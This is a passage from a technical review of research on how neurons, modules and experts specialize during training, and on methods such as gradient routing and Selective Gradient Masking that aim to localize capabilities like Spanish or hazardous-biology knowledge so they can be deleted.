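Competition between neurons makes it harder for a developer to remove a single capability. The ideal target would be a part of the network that serves only that capability, but such a part learns more slowly than parts the capability shares with others. If the shared parts are enough to produce the capability, they will have removed most of the error before the dedicated part has learned much. The developer must then either damage the shared parts or find a way to change how the network uses them.

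### Large training steps

The equations above assume very small training steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that larger steps can undo the concentration.

The explanation involves sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around a solution. If the step size is more than 2 divided by the sharpness, gradient descent keeps overshooting the solution in alternating directions and can't settle. For balanced pathways of equal depth, Kim and Lee prove that the sharpness is $L$ times the sum of $c^{2-2/L}$ over all pathways. With four layers and $s = 1$, the sharpness is 4 if one pathway does everything and 2.83 if two share the work equally, so concentrated solutions become unstable first as the step size grows.

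In the four-layer example, the split of 94 to 6 percent has a sharpness of 3.69 and is stable for step sizes up to 0.54. With a step size of 0.6, the leading pathway would still pull ahead at first. But as the network approached the solution, oscillations would shift strength to the other pathway until the sharpness fell to 3.33, at a split of about 84 to 16. With a step size of 0.7, the final split would be about 58 to 42.

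Only strong patterns spread out in this way. A pattern half as strong has a sharpness of just 1.41 when it is in one pathway, so it would stay there at all these step sizes. In a linear network, patterns that are rare in the data tend to be weak. Large steps may therefore spread common skills over many parts of a network and leave rare knowledge concentrated, which would help a developer who wants to remove the rare knowledge. Kim and Lee did not look into this. Their evidence comes from linear networks and one small tanh network, and they leave attention and mixtures of experts to future work.

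### Starting weights

In networks with only two layers, balanced pathways keep the ratio they start with. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that this ratio can change when the pathways are unbalanced.

In one model, each neuron is a two-layer pathway with input weights $w$ and an output weight $h$. The imbalance $\lambda = h^2 - |w|^2$ stays constant during training if the steps are small, and a pathway with a larger imbalance learns faster. If the faster neuron finishes learning before the slower one has properly started, the slower one stays nearly inactive and the network has specialized.

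Two neurons can start with the same strength and end with very different strengths. If neuron A has an input weight of 0.01 and an output weight of 1, and neuron B has 0.1 for both, each starts with a strength of 0.01. A's larger output weight gives its input weight a gradient ten times as large as B's. For a pattern of strength 1, the equations give A about 96 percent of the final strength and B about 4 percent. A developer could not predict this difference by comparing only the neurons' initial contributions.

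Jarvis and colleagues also tested nonlinear "student" networks that learn from a fixed teacher network, as in Kang and Oh's model. A student has specialized if each of its active neurons matches a particular neuron in the teacher. Earlier work had found that students specialize with S-shaped activation functions but not with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs. By choosing the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues produced a ReLU student that specialized and a student with an S-shaped function that did not. The activation function therefore doesn't determine specialization on its own, but the experiment doesn't show whether it matters more than the starting weights when developers set those weights in the usual way.

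In a further experiment, they trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress images into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. They varied the initialization gain, which scales the starting weights. With a low gain, each number tended to track a single property of the image, while with a high gain the numbers mixed several properties. The reconstruction error was about the same at either gain, so the training loss did not indicate how easy the network would be to interpret.

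### Gates and blocks of tasks

The order of the training data can also turn a small difference between parts into lasting specialization. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied a network with the output

$$y = \sum_p c_p W_p\, x,$$

where each $W_p$ is a weight matrix and $c_p$ is a gate that determines how much the matrix contributes. The network learns both by gradient descent. It trains on one task for a while, then on another, then on the first again, and so on, with no signal for which task is on.

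A gate and its matrix affect each other's learning. The gradient on a matrix is proportional to its gate, just as an expert's gradient is proportional to its weight in a mixture of experts. A matrix whose gate is nearly closed therefore keeps most of what it has learned about the other task. The gradient on a gate depends on how well its matrix matches the current error, so once a matrix fits one task closely, its gate opens quickly whenever that task returns.

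This feedback developed only when the gates adapted faster than the matrices and the training loss discouraged negative gates and kept the gates' overall size near 1. In the main experiment, the gates' time constant was about a fortieth of the matrices'. During the first few blocks, the network relearned both matrices for each task. After that, each matrix specialized in one task, and the network switched between tasks mostly by changing the gates, which it did faster each time. A version with equally fast gates and matrices, and without the extra loss terms, kept overwriting what it had learned.

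Sandbrink and colleagues report that longer blocks help, and that the model does better with blocks than with shuffled tasks. The equation suggests this is because the gates don't depend on the input $x$, so they can only separate tasks that occur at different times. If the tasks alternated at every step, the gates would barely move before the task changed, and both matrices would learn from both tasks.

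Language models usually train on shuffled text, which is the least favourable case for this kind of specialization. A mixture-of-experts router avoids this problem because it selects experts based on the token. Presenting data in blocks may matter more in later training, where developers often train on one kind of data at a time. So far, the only evidence outside linear networks comes from a small image classifier that switched between two tasks with handwritten digits.

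### How long specialization takes in wide networks

Even when neurons specialize, they may take a long time. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, calculated how this time grows with the width of a network. Their teacher and student each have one hidden layer of $k$ neurons, and the input dimension grows in proportion to $k$. Each training step uses a new random input.

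The student first learns the linear part of the teacher's function and then the quadratic part, if the activation function has one. The error falls considerably during this time, but no student neuron matches any particular teacher neuron. The neurons approximate the function collectively, so an ablation study at this stage would not find a separate role for any of them.

Specialization begins when individual student neurons start to match individual teacher neurons. The overlap $\omega$ between a student neuron and a teacher neuron, which is near 0 for no match and 1 for a perfect one, grows at a rate proportional to $\omega^{r-1}$, where $r$ depends on the activation function and is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. If a ReLU neuron has overlaps of 0.2 and 0.1 with two teacher neurons, the larger overlap grows eight times as fast. Because the growth rate rises more than proportionally with the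 overlap, a student neuron usually specializes to the teacher neuron it matched best at the start. Specialization takes a long time because all the overlaps start small, and it takes longer in wider networks, where they start even smaller.

| Activation function | $r$ | Increase in training steps when the width doubles, at a fixed learning rate | The same, at the highest learning rate the theory allows |
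|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 3 | 5.7 times | 8 times |
| ReLU | 4 | 8 times | 16 times |

These figures leave out logarithmic corrections. The last column is higher because random variation between examples requires a lower learning rate in wider networks. In simulations with up to 560 neurons and a fixed learning rate, specialization times followed the fixed-rate prediction. Zhou and colleagues think learning the quadratic part first suppresses much of the random variation, which would explain why the fixed rate still worked.

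Doubling the width in this setup only quadruples the number of weights. If developers increased the training data in proportion to the number of weights, a sufficiently wide network of this kind would never specialize. This result does not apply directly to language models, because text has far more structure than random inputs, and other studies that Zhou and colleagues cite found that structured inputs or repeated examples can speed up learning. The result does show that the loss can fall even when no neurons specialize.

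Early in specialization, several student neurons may match the same teacher neuron. ReLU students can also get stuck with some neurons pointing in exactly the wrong direction.

### What carries over to transformers

None of these studies trained a transformer, the architecture of current language models. Some of the mechanism still carries over because it follows from how gradients work. The neurons in a transformer layer add their outputs to a common hidden state and learn from a common loss, and the gradient on a neuron's input weights is multiplied by its output weights. In the gated layers that many language models use, including the experts described earlier, a signal passes through three matrices whose effects multiply, so growth should depend on weight size roughly as it does in a pathway with $L = 3$.

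The outcome of the competition is much less certain, partly because of the optimizer. The pathway equations assume plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a small gradient changes little at each step. AdamW rescales each weight's step, which largely removes these differences in step size. In the extreme case, every weight in both pathways grows by the same amount at each step, so the leader's relative advantage shrinks and depth no longer produces a winner. The three-layer example with starting strengths of 0.02 and 0.01 then ends with shares of about 55 and 45 percent, instead of 88 and 12 under plain gradient descent.

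Nonlinear networks may not favour neurons with a single role. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses gated linear pathways to analyse ReLU networks and reports "structured mixed selectivity", in which neurons respond to particular combinations of contexts rather than to one context each. This is consistent with Saxe and colleagues' finding that shared pathways have an advantage. A developer who wants a capability in one place in a transformer therefore has little reason to expect competition between neurons to put it there.

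## Competition between modules trained together

Developers can also divide a layer into modules before training and let the modules compete as units. This could give them parts to study or remove, but only if the modules come to do different jobs. A network is structurally modular if its connections are concentrated within groups of neurons, with few or weak connections between groups, and functionally specialized if those groups do different jobs. Researchers can measure structural modularity from the weights alone, but they have to run the network to measure functional specialization.

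### Separate wiring and separate jobs

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a small network whose structural modularity they could set exactly. Each of its two modules receives an image of a different handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the digits have the same parity (both odd or both even). In the ideal division of labour, each module recognizes its own digit and passes on only whether it is odd or even, which takes one bit.

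Both modules are fully connected inside. If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them exists, the standard measure of structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which is 0 for a fully connected network and approaches 0.5 as the connections between the modules disappear.

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with 100 neurons in each module. Its networks could show almost no specialization even at a $Q$ as high as 0.35. By the formula, such a network still has about 1,800 connections in each direction to carry its one bit. On two of the three measures, the modules began to specialize only above a $Q$ of 0.49, when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remained. The training loss doesn't penalize a module for learning the other digit as well, so modules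 probably learn it whenever enough information gets through.

Limits on resources changed this. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and specialization appeared around the size at which one module could no longer recognize both digits. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most. Specialization also weakened when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one then reveals a lot about the other. These results support the earlier suggestion that limited capacity favours a division of labour. They give less reason to expect specialization in large models, whose parts may have room for many tasks.

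In one variant, each module had its own output, and the module with the largest output value determined the answer. The training loss reached the other module only through the sparse connections between them. Béna and Goodman found less specialization in this variant, because one module often ended up making all the decisions and so had to recognize both digits. This looks like small-scale expert collapse, although they did not test whether a small early lead caused it.

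Specialization also varied while the network processed a single input. It dropped as soon as the modules exchanged information over many connections, so a description of what a module does may hold only for part of the computation.

### Training the weights to cluster

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried to get interpretable modules by changing the weights directly. Their measure, clusterability, is the share of squared weights that connect neurons in the same group:

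$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

If a layer has two equal groups and every weight within a group is twice as large as every weight between groups, $C$ is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Random weights would give 0.5. In an ordinary image classifier, $C$ was only about 0.6 for two groups, even though an algorithm had searched for groups with strong internal connections.

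Golechha and colleagues divided layers into four arbitrary blocks and added a reward for clusterability to the training loss. They tested whether each block was sufficient for a task by running the network with only that block active in the layer, and whether it was necessary by running the network with only that block switched off.

The training separated the weights but did not make the blocks more specialized than those of ordinary networks. In the image classifier, one block was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but blocks of the ordinary network also specialized in particular classes. In the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, blocks hardly specialized with or without the reward, and the clustered version performed worse. For about 80 percent of the samples, no single block of a clustered GPT-2 was enough for a correct prediction.

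A likely reason is that the reward affects only where the large weights are. All the blocks still contribute to the same output and learn from the same error, so each block can perform a quarter of every task.

Clustering did make circuits smaller in the image classifier. A circuit is the part of the network that remains after an algorithm removes every connection that doesn't matter for a given class. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61 percent more parameters on average than those in the clustered network. The connections between blocks make up about 0.4 percent of the network's parameters, so removing them can't explain the difference by itself. Someone tracing how the network recognizes a class would have less to examine, but still wouldn't know which block to delete.

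### Sparse Competitive Modules

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, leave the weights free and make modules compete for inputs. Their main experiments use a small image classifier with three fully connected hidden layers (fc1, fc2 and fc3) of 512 neurons each. They divide one or more of these layers into modules, usually four.

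For each image, the method computes every module's activation energy $E_k$, the square root of the sum of its neurons' squared activations. A softmax then turns the energies into shares $q_k$. With a temperature of 1, energies of 5, 4, 3 and 3 give shares of 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. A top-1 mask keeps the output of the module with the highest energy and sets the others to zero. The energies determine which module is selected, so the method has no separate router. The classification loss then updates only the selected module in that layer.

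A second loss shapes the competition itself. If $H$ is entropy and $\bar{q}$ is the average of the shares over a batch of images, this routing loss is

$$L_{\text{route}} = \text{average of } H(q) \text{ over images} \; - \; H(\bar{q}).$$

The first term is low when each image has a clear winner. The second rewards even use of the modules across the batch. With four modules, the extreme cases are as follows:

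| What happens | Average entropy per image | Entropy over the batch | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module wins every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All modules share every image equally | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Each image has a clear winner, and each module wins a quarter of the images | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

The first term creates a rich-get-richer loop by design. For the shares of 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent, a gradient step of size 1 would raise the winner's energy by 0.34 and lower the others by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12. So the module that is ahead on an image gets further ahead on it and on similar images. The second term keeps a module from extending that lead to the whole dataset, as load-balancing losses do for experts. Because the routing loss uses the shares from before the mask, it can also raise the energy of modules that aren't winning. In mixtures with hard top-1 routing, by contrast, an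 expert that never wins can be very hard to bring back into use.

The routing loss would be just as low if the modules divided the images by brightness. Only the classification loss uses the class labels, so only that loss could push the modules toward a more meaningful division. A module with about 128 neurons probably classifies its images better if they require similar features.

The main version of the method also lets the modules compete for neurons. Neurons and modules have positions on a ring, and each neuron belongs mostly to the modules nearest to it. Each module learns its width, but the total width is fixed, so one module can widen only if others narrow. A neuron near a boundary belongs partly to two modules, so the modules are less separate than four fixed blocks would be.

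### What the winning module reveals about the class

Rossigneux and Haroun measure specialization by the mutual information between an image's class $c$ and its winning module $k$:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{c,k} p(c,k)\, \ln \frac{p(c,k)}{p(c)\,p(k)}.$$

Here $p(c,k)$ is the share of images that belong to class $c$ and go to module $k$. If the class has no influence on which module wins, $p(c,k)$ equals $p(c)\,p(k)$ and the mutual information is zero. If all images of a given class go to a single module and four modules each get a quarter of the images, the mutual information reaches its maximum of $\ln 4$, about 1.39.

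On ImageNet-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, the network with four competing modules in fc2 reached 57.84 percent accuracy, compared with 58.77 percent for an ordinary network. Its mutual information was 0.649, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary network when that layer was divided into four blocks. A value of 0.649 would result if about 79 percent of each class's images went to one module and the rest were spread evenly over the other three. The ordinary network's value corresponds to about 37 percent, and chance would give 25 percent. A network trained for clusterability reached 57.67 percent accuracy with a mutual information of 0.049, so separating the weights again did little for specialization.

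The modules divided the classes partly along lines that people would recognize. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. Networks trained separately with more modules tended to subdivide these groups. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module when there were four modules, 28 percent also shared one when there were eight, twice the rate expected by chance.

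Rossigneux and Haroun compared their method with a learned router that chose among the same number of modules:

| Modules | Accuracy, competing modules | Accuracy, learned router | MI, competing modules | MI, learned router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.9% | 57.6% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 57.8% | 55.5% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 56.8% | 51.0% | 1.30 | 0.90 |

With 16 modules, each image uses only about 32 of the layer's 512 neurons. Even so, going from four modules to 16 lowers the competing modules' accuracy by only about one point, compared with more than six for the learned router. The absence of a router may not explain the smaller drop, because the training losses also differed. The learned router had a balancing penalty but no loss that rewarded a clear winner for each image. With four modules of fixed width, the competing modules also had lower mutual information (0.41) than the learned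 router.

Competition in the early layer fc1 lowered accuracy from 58.80 to 57.16 percent. (These figures are from the paper's table and give a drop of 1.64 points, but its text gives a drop of 3.04.) Competition raised accuracy by 0.1 points in fc2, by 0.3 in fc3, and by 1.3 when used in both. Each result comes from a single run, and the smaller gains are within the usual variation between runs. Rossigneux and Haroun's explanation for the loss in fc1 is that early features are still general, so restricting an image to one module cuts it off from computation that many classes share. This agrees with the finding of Saxe and colleagues that shared pathways have an advantage.

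### Switching modules off

Mutual information shows that a module responds to certain classes, but not that the network depends on it for them. Rossigneux and Haroun said a module owned a class if it won that class's images more often than any other module did. To test whether the network depended on each module for the classes it owned, they ablated one module at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on those classes with the drop on all others. The drops and gaps below are in percentage points, and the last column shows how evenly the four modules shared the classes.

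| Network | Layer | Drop, owned classes | Drop, other classes | Gap | Effective number of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing modules | fc2 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 3.99 |
| Ordinary | fc2 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 3.39 |
| Trained for clusterability | fc2 | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 2.48 |
| Competing modules | fc3 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 3.99 |
| Ordinary | fc3 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 3.32 |
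| Trained for clusterability | fc3 | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 1.71 |

In fc2, the gap for the competing modules is almost the same as for the ordinary network, whose "modules" are arbitrary blocks of neurons. The test probably produces much of this gap, because the owner of a class is the block that responds to it most strongly, and removing that block will usually hurt the class more than the average class. A positive gap is therefore weak evidence of specialization unless it clearly exceeds the ordinary network's, as it does in fc3, where the gap is 18 points for the competing modules and 7 for the ordinary network.

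The clustered network has the largest gap in fc2, but it divides the classes very unevenly. One module owns 69 of the 100 classes and another owns three. The small module has a gap of 55 points, so its three classes depend heavily on it, but most of what the network can do depends on the large module. The competing modules own between 23 and 28 classes each, and this more even division is their clearest advantage in this test. These figures come from one run per network.

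For a developer who wants to remove a capability, the absolute drops in accuracy matter more than the gaps. The network with competing modules in both layers was about 59 percent accurate. If the ablation test used the same sparse routing, accuracy on the average class was still about 37 percent after the removal of its owner in fc2, compared with 1 percent for guessing. The remaining modules could thus still classify many of that class's examples correctly. Removing a module also lowered accuracy on the other classes by 11 points, perhaps partly because neighbouring modules share neurons.

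### Modules that work only together

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the routing loss but without the mask, so that all four modules contributed to every answer. Which module was strongest still came to depend on the class of the image, so by that measure these modules were also specialized. But when they applied the mask after training and let only the strongest module run, accuracy fell sharply, so the modules could not be used independently.

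The cause is co-adaptation, in which parts come to depend on one another during training. Suppose the correct output for dogs is 10, and four modules trained together contribute 6, 2, 1 and 1. The first module always responds most strongly to dogs, so it looks like a dog specialist, but alone it produces only 6. If the mask were on during training, the error would be 4 whenever the first module ran alone, and training would push its output toward 10.

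Modules trained with the mask have the reverse problem. The other three were not trained to keep their output low on pictures of dogs, so running all four adds unwanted output to the correct 10. When Rossigneux and Haroun switched on all the modules of such a network, accuracy fell from 58.1 to 53.5 percent with competition in fc2, and from 59.4 to 36.2 percent with competition in both fc2 and fc3.

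A recognizable module may be enough for monitoring, where a developer only wants to know what kind of input the network is processing. But running a capability by itself, or removing one without harming the rest, requires modules that have learned to work without one another.

### Groups of experts in language models

The same distinction appears in mixture-of-experts language models. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained a standard model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, then, for each subject area in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, deleted all but the experts that the router used most. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 15. A more elaborate method of choosing the experts did not prevent the sharp decline. The experts that the router used most for a subject therefore could not handle it without the others.

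Their own model, EMO, has the same architecture but a different training rule. The router averages its probabilities over all the tokens of a document and selects a pool of experts with the highest averages, and each token may use only experts from that pool. An expert that the router favors on some tokens is therefore more likely to be used on the rest of the document. Since most documents stay on one subject, groups of experts come to specialize by subject. The load-balancing loss must cover many documents at once for this to work, as in the wide balancing of Qiu and colleagues.

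With the same deletions, EMO lost only about 1 and 3 points. The full EMO model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard one on four of five sets of tests and slightly higher on the fifth, MMLU.

In Wang, Bhagia and Min's model, the size of the expert pool mattered as much as the mask did for Rossigneux and Haroun's modules. When they trained with one fixed pool size, the model worked poorly with any other number of experts. They solved this by drawing a new size at random for every document, so the experts learned to work in groups of many sizes.

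They also tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, an earlier language model trained to have high mutual information between tokens and experts, an aim close to that of Rossigneux and Haroun's routing loss. It did no better than standard mixtures of experts, and its performance dropped considerably when fewer than 40 percent of the experts remained. High mutual information may therefore not be enough to produce usable modules in language models, even though it worked together with the mask in small image classifiers.

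The main tests of EMO show that the experts kept for mathematics can do most of the mathematics. The deleted experts might be able to do some of it too, so the tests do not establish that switching off the mathematics experts would remove the capability. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups of experts to block dangerous biomedical knowledge, but leave that to future work.

### Experts trained separately

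Developers can avoid competition during training by training each module separately. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for organizations that want to contribute to a shared language model without sharing their data. Each data owner starts from a public model with seven billion parameters and adds one expert, initially a copy of that model's feedforward layers (the part of a transformer that experts replace). The owner trains this expert on private data while the public expert and all shared layers, including attention, stay frozen.

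Each owner also trains one router row, starting from the average embedding (a vector that summarizes a text's content) of some of the owner's documents. To combine the experts, the developers place them side by side and stack their router rows, without any joint training. No expert can take learning signal from another, so the rich-get-richer loop between them never starts. The separation comes from which data trained which parameters, as it does when developers assign regions of a network to chosen data within a single training run.

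Separate training creates a different problem, since the experts have never been trained together. Training each expert alongside the frozen public model solves most of it. Each expert learns to complement the public model, and this makes it more compatible with other experts trained the same way. In a test with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 across 24 tasks. Without this coordination it averaged 38.8, not much better than the public model's 36.9.

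A data owner can later withdraw by removing its expert and router row. This deletes every parameter trained on the withdrawn data, which ablation can't guarantee for modules trained together. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

But the guarantee covers only data, not capabilities. A model trained only on the mathematics data scored 18.1 on coding tests, compared with 1.0 for the public model and 22.4 for a model trained on the code data. The mathematics data may contain some code, or mathematical and coding skills may overlap. In either case, removing the code expert would probably leave the model with much of its ability to write code.

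Separation is also harder to maintain after pretraining. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) used separate experts to add mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Keeping all the shared layers frozen made the experts considerably worse, so the researchers unfroze some shared layers during supervised fine-tuning and all of them during reinforcement learning, then averaged the resulting versions of those layers. Deleting an expert no longer removes all of its data's influence, because some remains in the averaged layers.

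The experts still interfered little with one another. The mathematics score was 57.9 with only the mathematics expert added and 56.2 after the other three were added. A capability can also spread beyond its own expert. The safety score rose from 51.3 to 74.9 before the safety expert was added, probably because the other experts had also trained on general instruction data. The safety expert then raised it to 94.0, so removing that expert would presumably return the score to about 75 rather than 51.

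## Assigning capabilities to chosen parameters during pretraining

In FLEXOLMO, the experts stay separate because each data owner's texts can change only that owner's expert. Gradient routing applies a similar rule within a single training run, so the parts of the network still learn at the same time. A developer picks a region of the network for a capability, such as knowledge of virology, and lets texts labeled as virology update only that region. If this works, deleting the region after training removes the capability.

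### Gradient routing in a two-region network

Suppose a network consists of a large general region and a small target region. For every training example $x$, the developer sets a mask $m_r(x)$ for each region $r$, and the region's parameters change by

$$\theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r - \eta\, m_r(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_r}.$$

A region with a mask of 1 learns from the example as usual, and a region with a mask of 0 does not change. The masks affect only learning, so both regions still contribute to the prediction on every example.

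Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They let the gradient pass only through the first 16 numbers for the digits 0 to 4, and only through the other 16 for 5 to 9. They also penalized large values in the encoding to encourage specialization. To check the split, they trained extra decoders to redraw all ten digits from one half of the encoding. The decoder given the second half drew 5 to 9 well, but drew nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation would not have come about by itself, because a network trained on only one set of digits learns an encoding that also works well for the other set.

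### Expand, route, ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure with three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the network from scratch. On target text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

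They tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on a collection of children's stories. The target was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They mainly compared it with data filtering, which means training a new model without the labeled target stories. When all target stories had labels, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on the target. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the target capability than filtering did. But gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the more data they routed, the worse it became.

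The result was more mixed in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). They then retrained the model briefly, first on web text and then on two of the hazardous texts. After this, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on hazardous biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The increase on hazardous biology was almost the same (0.17) when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so routing had moved more into those neurons than the ability to predict those tokens.

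### The absorption hypothesis

A developer with perfect labels could simply filter the data. Gradient routing is most interesting when labels are incomplete, because related knowledge seems to collect in the target region even when nobody routes it there. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the hidden state. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were among the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension.

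They call this effect absorption and propose that it happens in three steps. First, routing a limited set of data creates features in the target region that are useful for a broader task. Second, those features are also active on related, unrouted data, where they reduce prediction errors. Third, because the errors are smaller, training is less likely to produce the same features in the rest of the network.

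This is the rich-get-richer feedback from the earlier sections, except that the developer decides who gets the lead. The equations for competing pathways give a sense of how strong the effect could be. The following toy case is only an illustration and is not in the paper. A general pathway and a target pathway, each with two layers, start at a strength of 0.01. Together they have to learn one pattern of strength 1 that occurs only in target texts. A fraction $f$ of those texts is labeled and updates only the target pathway, while the remaining texts update both. Since both pathways respond to the same remaining error,

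$$\frac{c_{\text{general}}}{0.01} = \left(\frac{c_{\text{target}}}{0.01}\right)^{1-f},$$

and learning stops when the two strengths add up to 1.

| Target texts with labels | General pathway's final share of the pattern |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 2.5% |

Deleting the target pathway would remove 90 percent of the pattern if half the texts were labeled. Filtering out the labeled half instead would remove none of it in the long run, because the model could learn the whole pattern from the unlabeled half.

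The calculation depends on both pathways being active on unlabeled texts. If the target pathway were switched off for them, the general pathway would receive the full error and learn the whole pattern. Cloud and colleagues saw something like this with DEMix, an older design in which each layer has one expert per domain and only one runs at a time. Whenever some target stories lacked labels, deleting the target expert improved the model on target stories, because the general expert had trained on the unlabeled ones and on far more data overall.

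### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a refined version called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve some attention heads and some neurons in every layer for the target and divide the training data into three groups:

| Data | Reserved region during prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as target | On | Reserved only |
| Labeled as other | Off | General only |
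| Unlabeled | On | Both |

The rule for data labeled as other is meant to prevent co-adaptation. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested gradient masking without this rule. Repeated texts updated only one group of neurons and all other texts updated only the remaining neurons, but every neuron stayed active. As training went on, deleting the first group hurt the model's general performance more and more. The general neurons were never updated on the repeated texts, but they had adapted to the outputs of neurons that were. Turning the reserved region off for part of training trains the general parameters to work without it.

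Shilov and colleagues also changed where the mask applies. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the error signal from passing back through a layer, which alters what the earlier layers learn. Selective Gradient Masking lets the signal through and then discards the updates to general parameters. Blocking the signal made training much less efficient. In a comparison on Wikipedia text, a model trained with the older method finished about where a filtered model was after a fifth of its training.

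The first experiments use a model with 64 million parameters, trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. Spanish is the target capability, and the region reserved for it is one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. Because the researchers knew the language of every story, they could withhold any share of the labels. At every rate of missing labels, the model ended up worse at Spanish than a filtered model, as intended. It was also slightly worse at English. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, its English matched that of a filtered model that had completed 80 percent of its training.

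### Measuring leakage

Some Spanish still reaches the general parameters from the unlabeled stories. To measure how much, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve relating the number of Spanish training tokens to the loss on Spanish. They then deleted the reserved region from a model trained with their method, measured its loss on Spanish, and used the curve to find how many Spanish tokens would have produced the same loss.

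When a fifth of the Spanish had no label, the model had seen 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7 percent. Roughly 150 unlabeled tokens taught the remaining parameters as much as one token would have in ordinary training. For data filtering the ratio is 1 by definition, since a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

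Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent in this model as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more at every rate of missing labels. The method may therefore work better as models grow, but the models tested span only a factor of eight in size and are all far smaller than the language models people use. The larger models also had more training data, and the reserved region was the same absolute size in every model, so model size alone might not explain the trend.

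The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting parameters can push the probabilities of Spanish words near zero, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge remains. In their other tests, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by fitting one adjustable constant per token before measuring the loss. They omitted this correction when measuring leakage, to keep the comparison across model sizes simple, so any artificially high loss would look like successful removal. Spanish is also an easy target because it shares relatively few words with English, whereas hazardous and harmless biology share much more vocabulary.

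### Testing the explanation with gradient norms

Low leakage shows that the method copes with missing labels, but not that absorption is the reason. To test this explanation, Shilov and colleagues fed new stories to a trained bilingual model without masks and measured the size of the gradient in each region relative to the size of its parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved region than in the general one, and English stories did the opposite. Relative gradients in the reserved region were also much larger for Spanish than for English.

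The measurements do not justify their claim that this confirms absorption. The model had trained with perfect labels, so no Spanish story had ever updated its general parameters. The test therefore shows how a model with complete separation handles new text. It provides little evidence about whether the separation forms when many labels are missing, which is the situation absorption is meant to explain.

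The general parameters are a problem too, because their gradients were only slightly smaller for Spanish than for English. Unlabeled Spanish would therefore still change them a good deal. Since the reserved region has only about 3 percent of the heads and neurons, an equal relative change would also be much larger in absolute terms in the general region. Shilov and colleagues note that this doesn't fit well with the low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, because a large update to the general parameters need not improve the model's Spanish, but they did not measure direction. Ward, Hu and colleagues later tried gradient routing in fine-tuning and did not find a strong separation of gradient norms either (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026).

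### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

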